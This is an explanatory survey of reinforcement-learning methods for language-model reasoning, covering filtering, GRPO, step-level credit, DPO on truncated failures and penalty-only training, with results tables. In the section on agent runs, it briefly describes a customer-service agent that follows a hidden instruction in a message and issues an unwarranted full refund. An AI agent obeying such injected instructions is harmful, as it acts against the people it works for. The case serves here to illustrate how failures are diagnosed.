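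Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in practice in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem, and tuned each algorithm separately. One version of filtering used the successful attempts unchanged. The other, RAFT++, corrected for changes in the model since it wrote the attempts and limited the size of each update, as PPO and GRPO do. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests.

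| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Plain filtering | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce with +1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat the other two methods that use failures. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then the output of the model trained with RAFT++ was much less varied, which Xiong and colleagues think left it with fewer new solutions to learn from. When they allowed larger increases in the probability of individual tokens, the Llama model's output stayed more varied and its later results improved. So failures help partly by keeping the output varied, which a developer can also do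 by other means.

Penalties sometimes harmed training. Xiong and colleagues found that plain Reinforce did much better when they removed the problems on which all four attempts had failed. GRPO ignores such problems automatically, and they conclude that this is its main advantage over Reinforce. But subtracting each group's mean reward also gives every attempt at such a problem a score of zero, and this alone did not improve training, which fits their explanation poorly.

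### When no attempt succeeds

If the solver never solves a problem, filtering leaves no attempts at that problem to train on. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, sampled groups of attempts at difficult olympiad-style problems and found that, at the start of training, more than 80% of the groups contained no successful attempt. GRPO gets no training signal from these groups either.

Successes are rare on long tasks, even if the solver is reasonably good at each step. If a task has ten steps and the solver gets each one right half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. Filtering discards the rest, although on average about half of their steps are right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a learner that judges whole runs by their outcome can't in general combine the good beginning of one run with the good ending of another, even with unlimited data. Methods that estimate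 the value of each intermediate situation can combine them.

### Wrong steps inside correct solutions

The successful attempts that filtering keeps can also contain errors. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied how these errors affect training. They used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time, to write new mathematics problems with solutions, and trained much smaller models on them. They then tested the small models on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

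Training on more correct solutions reduced errors, but slowly. The error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of training problems, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. If these trends continued, halving the error rate would take about 100 times as much data on GSM8K and a million times as much on MATH.

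Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem from a small model that had already trained on larger models' solutions. They kept up to four correct and varied solutions per problem and trained a fresh copy of the small model on those. This copy did as well as one trained on the larger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Even one self-generated solution per problem worked better than one from the larger model. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the higher probability the small model already gave its own kind of solution, which left it less need to memorise.

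When the researchers kept the same problems and added more self-generated solutions, up to 50,000, accuracy levelled off on MATH and eventually fell on GSM8K. They suspected that spurious steps in the solutions were the cause, because their filter checked only the final answer.

To test whether spurious steps could cause this decline, Setlur and colleagues took steps after which the model usually went on to a wrong answer and inserted them at random places in correct solutions. One altered solution, to a problem about the weight of Kevin's laptop, includes the claim that Kevin himself is 2 pounds. Every altered solution still ended with the right answer, so all would have passed the filter. A model trained on them did worse than the model that had generated the solutions, and often produced more steps of this kind. The experiment shows that such steps can do harm, but not how much they contributed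 to the original decline, because the researchers had made them much more common than they naturally are.

### The value and advantage of a step

To find spurious steps, Setlur and colleagues needed a way to judge a step without a person reading it. They define the *value* of step i as the chance of reaching the right answer from that point:

Q_i = P(right final answer | the problem and steps 1 to i).

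The solver can estimate this by writing many completions from the same point and counting how many end correctly. The *advantage* of a step is the change it makes:

A_i = Q_i − Q_(i−1).

Amin and colleagues measured the advantage of a robot's movement in a similar way, in time saved instead of the chance of success.

Setlur and colleagues examined a solution to a maths problem about Betty, who wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The task is to find how much more she needs. The solution reaches the right answer, $5, but doubles the price of the wallet along the way for no reason. They show their estimates for the solution only as shades of colour, with the spurious step marked as low, so the percentages below are invented for illustration.

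| Step in the solution | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 70% | |
| Her grandparents give 2 × 15 = 30 | 75% | +5 |
| She receives 30 + 15 = 45 | 80% | +5 |
| The money she needs is 100 × 2 = 200 | 20% | −60 |
| She needs 100 / 2 = 50 in total | 85% | +65 |
| She still needs 50 − 45 = 5 | 99% | +14 |

Training a model to imitate this solution makes it more likely to write all five steps, including the third. The model also learns to write the correct fourth step after a line about $200, and it may learn that line as part of the method.

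Setlur and colleagues usually kept at most four solutions to each problem, so most partial solutions would appear only once in the training data, with a single next step. The model learns to imitate that step whether it helped or not. Exact filtering would avoid this problem. If the solver wrote thousands of continuations from the end of the second step, few of those that included the $200 line would succeed, so that line would be rarer among the successes than among all the attempts.

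### Contrasting steps instead of whole solutions

A natural remedy is to train on failures as well. Setlur and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which learns from pairs consisting of a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻. Let π(y) be the probability the model gives to a text, and π₀(y) the probability it gave before this training. DPO increases the difference

β [ log (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ],

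where β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour.

A model trained on pairs of whole correct and incorrect solutions was no better than one trained only on correct solutions, and it got worse as the number of problems grew. Adjusting β didn't fully prevent this. Xiong and colleagues also found that repeated rounds of whole-solution DPO did worse than plain filtering on their Qwen model, at 48.8% against 52.3%. Setlur and colleagues' explanation is that this training encourages every step of the correct solution, including spurious ones, and discourages every step of the incorrect solution, including good ones.

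They got much better results by cutting each incorrect solution off at the point where it went wrong, a method that other researchers had introduced earlier that year:

1. Train a model on correct solutions, then sample eight incorrect solutions to each problem from it.
2. After each step of an incorrect solution, sample five completions and check whether any of them reaches the right answer.
3. Find the first step from which none of them does.
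4. Discard everything after that step, and use the shortened solution as the rejected text in a pair with a correct solution.
5. Train on these pairs with DPO.

The comparison leaves out everything after the fatal step, so training doesn't penalise the model for reasonable work that followed from an earlier mistake. The test for a fatal step is rough, because even if 30% of completions from a step succeed, there is a 17% chance that five in a row fail.

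Setlur and colleagues found that these per-step contrasts worked as well as training on eight times as many problems with correct solutions alone. On their fitted curves, eight times the data corresponds to about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH. The comparison is based on the number of problems, not computing time, and per-step contrasts need a lot of sampling. If the incorrect solutions average six steps, the procedure generates 240 completions for every problem.

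The same search can find spurious steps in solutions that reach the right answer. If most completions from a step fail, that step is probably spurious, and the solution cut off at that step can serve as a rejected text. Adding these pairs reduced errors on MATH at every dataset size. The model that had been trained on the deliberately altered solutions also gained more than 6% in accuracy from per-step contrasts.

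Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each step by a factor proportional to exp(A/β). In this version, the two texts in a pair differ only in their final step, so the probability of the shared beginning cancels out of the DPO formula, leaving only the final steps to compare. In Betty's problem, suppose the solver has worked out that she receives $45 and may next write either the $200 line, with a value of 20%, or the $50 line, with a value of 85%. Exact filtering would multiply the odds in favour of the $50 line by 85/20, or about 4. With β at 0.3, the setting used for GSM8K, the idealised contrast would multiply them by exp(0.65/0.3), or about 9.

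The version in the main experiments paired texts with different beginnings, so there was no shared opening to cancel out. The rejected text still included good steps from before the one that made the attempt fail, and training may have made those good steps somewhat less probable.

Per-step contrasts also depend on the solver making informative mistakes. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a small model that had to find paths through simple networks. Two paths led from a central point, and the model had to write out the one that ended at a given destination. Only the first move was difficult, because the rest of the path could be copied from the description of the network. Imitation gradually taught the model to memorise the right first move for each training example. Introducing per-step contrasts after 60 or 200 rounds of imitation made the model much better at new networks, but introducing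 them after 580 rounds made no difference. By then the model had memorised the training examples so well that its completions nearly always succeeded, and the first move no longer stood out as critical.

### Replacing the first wrong step

Harder problems cause the opposite difficulty, because nearly all completions fail. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They located the first error in a failed solution and had the model continue from just before or just after it. The model's completions were correct 0.073% of the time from before the error and 0.071% of the time from after it. Resampling could hardly have found the error, since the success rates were almost the same.

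Yang and colleagues had the model compare its own attempt with a reference solution, identify the first wrong step and write a replacement for that step alone. Continuing from the replacement raised the success rate to 1.56% and the number of problems solved at least once from 29 to 80. Without the reference solution, the model's replacements raised the success rate only to 0.17%.

They then trained the model to imitate the correct beginning of each attempt followed by the replacement step. This is positive-only training, like training on the corrected robot runs that Zheng and colleagues collected. The model did better when the training text left out the rest of the solution. Of 235 problems, it solved 202 at least once after training on the beginning and the replacement step, but only 111 when the text also included the successful continuation. Yang and colleagues had expected this because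 they thought copying complete solutions would make the model explore less.

After further reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on 40 olympiad-level problems was nearly 14% higher than before any of this training. In more than 60% of the failed attempts that Yang and colleagues examined, the first error came after the fiftieth step, so penalizing the whole attempt would also penalize dozens of correct steps.

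### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

The same problem affects AI agents, which take long series of actions such as searching the web, opening files and running code. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that training on final outcomes can reinforce redundant actions in successful runs and suppress useful ones in failed runs.

It isn't always clear which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful action is issuing the refund, but the mistake is the decision just before it.

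*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Using this definition requires someone to know the ideal action at each step. Shah's method, which needs only the agent itself, returns to a step, lets the agent choose again, runs the rest of the task many times and measures how often the result is still bad.

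Choosing again at an early step also changes every later step, including the real mistake, so harmless early steps can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the failure on the latest step at which a new choice still makes a measurable difference to the outcome.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, so testing one step at a time assigns the full blame to each. Shah divides the blame using *Shapley values*, which average the effect of each step over every order in which the steps could be added. In an artificial test, each of two mistakes recurred in 30% of reruns, so both recurred in 9%, and rerunning the two steps together prevented the failure 91% of the time. The method assigned 44 and 45 of those 91 percentage points to the two mistakes and almost none to an irrelevant third step. Shah checked the method only on small artificial systems like this one, where the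 cause was known in advance.

An easier option is to have a language model read the record of a run and name the decisive step. Shah reports that the best accuracy for this approach is only about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs.

Other researchers have used step-level credit to train agents. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching through documents. After each search or other tool call, a frozen copy of the original model measures how probable the right answer has become, given everything the agent has found so far. Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The basic credit for a tool call is

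log (d_before / d_after).

A call that reduces d from 4 to 2 earns a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that raises d from 2 to 4 loses the same amount. The credits for a whole run add up to log(first d / last d), so an agent gains nothing by adding pointless searches. Tao and colleagues also passed some credit back to earlier calls, because a search may help only when the agent opens one of the results. They added these credits to GRPO's usual score for the final answer.

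Adding step-level credit to GRPO raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 29.5% to 34.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 32.5% to 38.1% for one with 30 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run. When Tao and colleagues gave the step-level credit too much weight, accuracy on the main benchmark fell back to about GRPO's level. The method also needs a short, known answer whose probability it can track, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing a long report.

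*TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a method that reruns parts of a task to determine whether each step was necessary or redundant. The method then removes redundant steps and corrects errors in old runs so that the agent can learn from the improved versions.

In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent diagnose its own runs. After each run, the agent learns whether it succeeded and lists its errors, giving the type of each error, the step where it happened and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any entry whose quotation doesn't match the step. The system then estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed runs at the same task, and distributes a penalty over the steps where the errors occurred. It caps the penalty, so a step in a successful run always scores higher overall than one in a failed run.

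These penalties distinguish between runs even when all failed or all succeeded. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 95% of groups provided a usable training signal, compared with 41% for GRPO. The penalties also ranked the decisive step higher than chance. Zhu and colleagues gave each failed run a score of 1 if the decisive step had the largest penalty, 1/2 if it had the second largest, and so on. The average was 0.494, compared with 0.266 for a random order. But a language model judged which step was decisive, and the results on Who&When suggest that such judgements are often wrong.

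The agent with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 91% of the household tasks after this training, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. Much of the difference came from an earlier stage, in which the agent learned to imitate a stronger model's diagnoses of failed and successful runs. When GRPO started from the agent trained in that stage, it reached 71.6% without any step-level penalties. Adding the penalties improved results further only where the runs were long. On questions that needed only a few searches, GRPO from the same starting point scored 45.7%, compared with 43.8% for the full method.

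## Lowering the probability of wrong answers

The penalties in these agents always came on top of a reward for success, so the results can't show what penalties achieve alone. To find out, researchers have split reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong check into two halves and trained models on each half separately. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the solver gives attempt y to problem x, and let E_x stand for the average over the training problems. Training minimises one of these objectives:

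L_reward = −E_x Σ_(correct y) π(y | x)

L_penalty = +E_x Σ_(wrong y) π(y | x)

Minimising L_reward makes correct attempts more probable, and minimising L_penalty makes wrong ones less probable. The sum of the two losses is the usual objective with scores of +1 and −1.

Suppose a solver gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and some third answer 10% of the time. The softmax update rule with a step size of 1 gives these results:

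| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After penalising the wrong answer | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| After rewarding the right answer | 32% | 59% | 9% |

The reward raises the probability of the right answer more than the penalty does, but it also lowers the probability of the third answer, which might be another correct solution. Rewards lower the logits of all the options the solver didn't sample, while penalties raise them, so rare correct methods tend to disappear under rewards but not under penalties. Penalties can also preserve nonsense answers. In the example, an option with almost no probability becomes about 9% more probable each time the solver is penalised for the wrong answer.

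Penalties don't help all the alternatives equally. The right answer was 3 times as probable as the third answer before the penalty and is 3.7 times as probable afterwards. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) similarly proves that, for a single choice, stronger penalties favour alternatives that are already likely. A penalty can even make the right answer less likely. If the third answer is also wrong, penalising the solver for it raises the main wrong answer from 60% to 71% and lowers the right answer to 26%.

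Averaged over many fresh attempts, filtering and penalties push the solver in the same direction, so adding penalties to filtering only made the average step longer. If the third answer in the example is wrong, either method alone changes the three logits by an average of −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03.

Real training uses few attempts per problem, so luck affects the result. Suppose a solver has two correct methods, uses each half the time and never fails. Penalties leave it unchanged, because there is nothing to penalise. When rewards are used instead, the probability of the sampled method rises from 50% to 73%, so the solver is more likely to use it again. The average change is zero, but sampling one method repeatedly by chance can almost eliminate the other.

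### Training on each half separately

Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison in their 2025 study of negative reinforcement. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts at each problem. Rewards-only training updated the model only on correct attempts, and penalties-only training updated it only on wrong ones.

They measured *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A high k reveals whether the model can still produce a range of solutions, since a single success among many different attempts is enough. If n attempts at a problem include c correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

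1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct attempt in 256, Pass@1 is 0.4% and Pass@16 is 6.25%.

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
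| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH nearly as much as PPO and GRPO did, although the model never trained on a correct attempt. They also preserved the range of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. Rewards alone improved accuracy on a single attempt but narrowed that range. With 16 attempts per problem, the rewards-only model already solved fewer problems than the untrained model on MATH, AIME and AMC 2023.

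The AIME results at k = 256 are weak evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The model trained only on penalties solved two more problems than the untrained model. The drop from 96.9% to 91.2% on MATH is better evidence that training only on rewards reduces variety.

As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.1 and left the penalties at full strength (last row of the table). This matched PPO's accuracy on single MATH attempts and lost almost nothing at k = 256.

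Qwen3-4B can answer directly or reason at length first, which its developers call thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking mode off. Penalties alone brought its Pass@k on MATH to 94.0% at k = 1 and 98.0% at k = 64, and GRPO brought it to 93.9% and 98.2%. The original model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% with thinking mode on, so both methods mostly made an existing ability available in the other mode. Training with rewards alone didn't do this, and it lowered Pass@k on MATH and AMC.

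Zhu and colleagues also found that training with only penalties made the model worse if it continued for hundreds of steps. The version with weak rewards didn't have this problem.

### Why a later study disagreed

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and concluded that training needs both correct and incorrect answers. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail.

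| Model | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improved, but less than with both | improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | guessed answers without reasoning | no steady progress, some garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | became worse | became worse |

Both failures of Qwen3-8B-Base are consistent with how single updates work. Rewards for correct final answers strengthened shorter and shorter solutions until the model wrote only the answer. Penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of it went to irrelevant ones. Every penalty on another token can slightly raise an irrelevant token's probability, but a penalty lowers that probability only if the model happens to write the irrelevant token.

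The two studies' results mostly agree for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model both used, and differ mainly for the other models. Tang and colleagues found that penalties alone did about as well as DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B at k = 32. In Zhu and colleagues' results for the same model on AIME 2025 at k = 32, penalties alone scored 34.6% and GRPO 32.8%, a difference of about half a problem.

Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason well, so when penalties made wrong answers less likely, good alternatives could become more likely. Qwen3-8B-Base had only been pretrained and probably had fewer good alternatives. But prior ability can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek model had learned from a strong reasoning model's solutions and still got worse.

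The training also differed. Tang and colleagues used a different problem set, DAPO-Math, and trained for 300 steps, long enough for the decline that Zhu and colleagues had noticed to appear. They also split each batch of 512 into groups of 32, which allows 16 updates before the model produces new attempts. Zhu and colleagues split 1,024 into groups of 256, which allows about four. With more updates per batch, more of the penalties fall on answers the model has already begun to avoid. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

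Tang and colleagues then varied the weights of rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and got the best validation results when rewards had half the weight of penalties. This ratio is on a different scale from Zhu and colleagues' 0.1, because DAPO's scores add up to zero for each problem, so rewards and penalties start with equal total weight. With Zhu and colleagues' method, a problem with six correct attempts and two wrong ones has a total reward weight of 0.6 and a total penalty weight of 2, a ratio of 0.3. The two settings are therefore fairly close on problems the solver usually gets right, and further apart on hard ones.

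Tang and colleagues also tested Zhu and colleagues' weighted method, which beat DAPO by about one point on average on all three models. Penalties alone had failed on two of these models, but adding a small reward was enough to make penalty-heavy training work.

### What entropy measures

Researchers often track the variety of a solver's output by its *entropy*, −Σ p log p, averaged over the choices it makes. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In the three-answer example, entropy starts at 0.90. Penalising the wrong answer raises it to 0.98, and rewarding the right answer lowers it to 0.89.

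Both studies found that entropy fell quickly when training with rewards alone and stayed high with penalties alone. Training with both usually lowers it, though more slowly than rewards alone. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many standard algorithms reduce entropy as they train, and reports that models that preserve it are better at learning further tasks.

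*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that rewards alone lower entropy and penalties alone raise it, if the scores are binary and average zero. This can't be true of every solver, because rewards alone and penalties alone produce average updates in the same direction. In the example, that average update raises entropy because it takes probability from a dominant wrong answer. The tendency is still reliable enough to be useful. *EntroPIC* sets a target for entropy and shifts weight from penalties to rewards when entropy is above it, and from rewards to penalties when entropy is below it.

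The effect also depends on which tokens training penalises. Tang and colleagues found that stronger penalties on probable tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on improbable ones lowered it. The earlier example, where penalising the third answer strengthened the main wrong one, shows the second case. They therefore doubled the weight of the most probable fifth of tokens in wrong attempts and the least probable fifth in correct ones, then returned both weights to normal over 200 steps. This beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on average. However, they chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

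High entropy isn't valuable in itself, since garbled text also has high entropy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its entropy high by varying plausible tokens that all lead to invalid reasoning. Pass@k is a better measure of useful variety because only correct attempts raise it.

### Open-ended questions

For many questions, a program cannot mark answers as right or wrong. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of open-ended medical questions, using a reward that combined format, similarity to a reference answer and a language model's rating of the reasoning. They treated an attempt as positive if its reward was at least the average for that question, and as negative otherwise. A "negative" answer may therefore be quite good if the other attempts were better.

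On one set of questions, the model's reasoning was rated higher after training on rewards alone (0.783) than after training on penalties alone (0.544). Similarity in meaning to the reference answer was higher with penalties alone (0.792) than with rewards alone (0.688). Training on both gave intermediate scores.

On the other set, penalties worked best with about five times the weight of rewards. At that ratio, overlap with the wording of the reference answer was 0.335 to 0.337, compared with 0.301 and 0.312 in two equal-weight results. But Zeng and colleagues compared the weights only on the two similarity measures, not on the rating of the reasoning, where penalties alone had done worst. If sound reasoning matters most, rewards may therefore need more than a fifth of the weight of penalties.

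### Negative self-distillation

A model can generate its own bad example to move away from, even without a reference answer. In ordinary *distillation*, a model learns to imitate the probabilities of a teacher, usually a stronger model. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to move away from its teacher's probabilities. The model attempts a problem, then writes an instruction meant to make itself reason badly about it, for instance by acting as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model, given this instruction, serves as the negative teacher.

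Much of what a careless reasoner writes is ordinary language, and penalising all of it would damage the model. (*ResRL* (2026) raises the same concern about penalising whole wrong answers, which share many valid tokens with correct ones.) Pei and colleagues therefore compare two probabilities for each token in the model's own attempt: p_neg, from the copy with the bad instruction, and p_ref, from a copy without it. They penalise the token only to the extent that the instruction makes it more likely. If p is the token's current probability in the model being trained, the penalty is

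max(0, p_neg − p_ref) / (2 − p).

A token that rises from 30% to 70% under the bad instruction gets a weight of 0.4, and one that becomes less likely gets a weight of zero. The denominator keeps the penalty's effect on the logit small when the model gives a token a probability near 100%, as it often does with punctuation. Another term keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Without it, training collapsed after about 120 steps.

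Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the correct solution added only 1.0 point.

It is less clear what the models learned to avoid. When Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article, the method worked nearly as well, so the gains can't depend much on realistically imitating careless reasoning. The main tests had thinking mode off, and the 4-billion-parameter model's use of words such as "Wait" rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per response. Like Zhu and colleagues' penalties, the method may have partly restored a style of reasoning the model already used in thinking mode. But Pei and colleagues report that it also beat the alternatives with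 thinking mode on, so this is probably not the full explanation.

### When a solver is nearly always right

Penalties on real mistakes become rarer as a solver improves. If it gets a problem right 97% of the time, about 61% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failures, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, made failures more common by starting the model partway through a failed attempt. They sampled 128 attempts at each MATH training problem from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and selected the 2,147 problems it had failed between one and seven times. For each problem, they cut one failed attempt off at nine different points, had the model continue from each, and kept the point where its success rate was closest to 50%. Reinforcement learning then started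 from those points. The failed beginning is treated as part of the question, so the model learns to recover from it without being trained to write it.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 problems from the beginning | 40.7% |
| The same problems from failed beginnings | 44.5% |
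| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

Old problems supplied with the beginnings of failed attempts were thus about as useful as new problems. Cutting every failed attempt in half gave 44.3%, so searching for the best point to cut made little difference. After training levelled off, a second round with fresh failures reached 45.0%.

The model also became better at recovering from mistakes. When Kim and colleagues gave the original model the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell 12 points, from 50.3% to 38.3%. The trained model's accuracy fell 6.5 points, from 53.4% to 46.9%. The model trained on new problems lost 16.9 points, so its higher overall accuracy didn't make it more robust.

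The trained model also benefited less from good beginnings. Being given the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 20 for the original model. It had practised only from bad beginnings, so it may have become too ready to abandon the reasoning it was given. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model. Training from bad beginnings also uses rewards as well as penalties, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of penalties alone.

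*Beyond Variance* (2026) pairs an easy problem that the solver occasionally fails with a hard one that it occasionally solves, so that each update contains both an informative penalty and an informative reward.

### New abilities or existing ones

Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge, because the probability removed from a wrong answer goes mainly to alternatives that were already likely. A penalty can still supply a missing fact when there are few alternatives. For example, marking "yes" as wrong on a yes-or-no question shows that the answer is "no". Learning that an answer with probability p is wrong provides log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits of information. That is about 1.3 bits for a wrong answer the model gave 60% of the time, but only about 0.001 bits for one it gave 0.1% of the time. Penalties therefore provide little information when the model's guesses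 are spread over thousands of possibilities.

Tang and colleagues argue that penalties help a model discover new reasoning. They counted how many short word sequences in each attempt had never appeared earlier in training, and found the most when the model was trained with penalties alone. But new sequences aren't necessarily useful, and garbled text would score highly on this measure.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with only a few public tests for each. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but about a fifth of the programs that passed were wrong too. Xu and colleagues therefore penalised failures and never rewarded passes. They scaled each penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that had passed, so problems with no passing attempt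 had no effect on training. The table gives Pass@k in per cent on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| Scaled penalties only | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO was much better for a user who wants a single attempt, although some of the programs it rewarded were wrong. Penalties were better at making at least one of many attempts correct. Xu and colleagues interpret the result at k = 512 as a real expansion of what the model can do, but it could also come from raising very small probabilities. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts has a 5% chance of turning up among 512, and one that appears once in 200 has a 92% chance. This difference matters a great deal in practice, even if the original model could in principle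 have written the same program.

Penalties can also produce new behaviour by combining existing skills. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with a version that ignores failed attempts, on a game where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Their model was better at checking an equation than at finding one. Penalising a wrong attempt also lowers the probability of ending the response there, and some of that probability went to continuations such as "Wait" followed by another check. The model trained with penalties made more and more checks per response and was more accurate than the one trained without them, whose number of checks levelled off.

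Making more guesses can help a solver even if no single guess gets better. If each guess fails independently with probability p and the solver always recognises a correct one, all k guesses fail with probability p^k. When p is 0.9, the solver succeeds 10% of the time with one guess and 88% of the time with 20.

This works only if the solver can check its guesses. Penalties helped the same model far less with multiplying long numbers, where it could rarely check its work. Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on correct multiplications that included checks of the intermediate steps. After that, reinforcement learning led to longer attempts, and accuracy kept improving as the model was allowed to write more.

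## How penalties go wrong

A penalty lowers the probability of one answer but contains no information about which answer should replace it. Suppose a solver gives one wrong answer a probability of 90%, the right answer 9% and another wrong answer 1%. The table shows the effect of one training step of size 1 under the softmax update rule.

| | Favourite (wrong) | Right answer | Third answer (wrong) |
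|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After penalising the third answer | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| After penalising the favourite | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| After imitating the right answer | 61.0% | 37.3% | 1.7% |

Penalising the third answer more than halves the probability of the right one, even though the third answer is wrong. If the solver removed the third answer and split its 1% between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, the right answer would rise to 9.1%. But the penalty raises each remaining answer's logit by the step size times that answer's own probability, so the favourite's logit rises by 0.90 and the right answer's by only 0.09. Two more penalties like this would reduce the right answer to 0.7%.

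A solver that trains on its own attempts runs much less risk. It gives the favourite 90 times as often as the third answer, so most penalties fall on the favourite. If training penalises each wrong answer as often as the solver gives it, the favourite's logit falls by an average of 0.081 per attempt and the right answer's rises by 0.082. The harmful step becomes common only when the negative examples are off-policy, for instance from another model.

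### Penalties without a floor

Imitation minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. That loss can't go below zero, but a penalty minimises log p, which has no lower limit. It is about −4.6 when p is 1% and −13.8 when p is one in a million, and halving p always reduces it by 0.69. Training on a fixed set of failures can therefore keep reducing the loss by making answers that are already very unlikely even rarer.

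In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then trained it on all of them with scores of +1 and −1. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most responses had no recognisable final answer.

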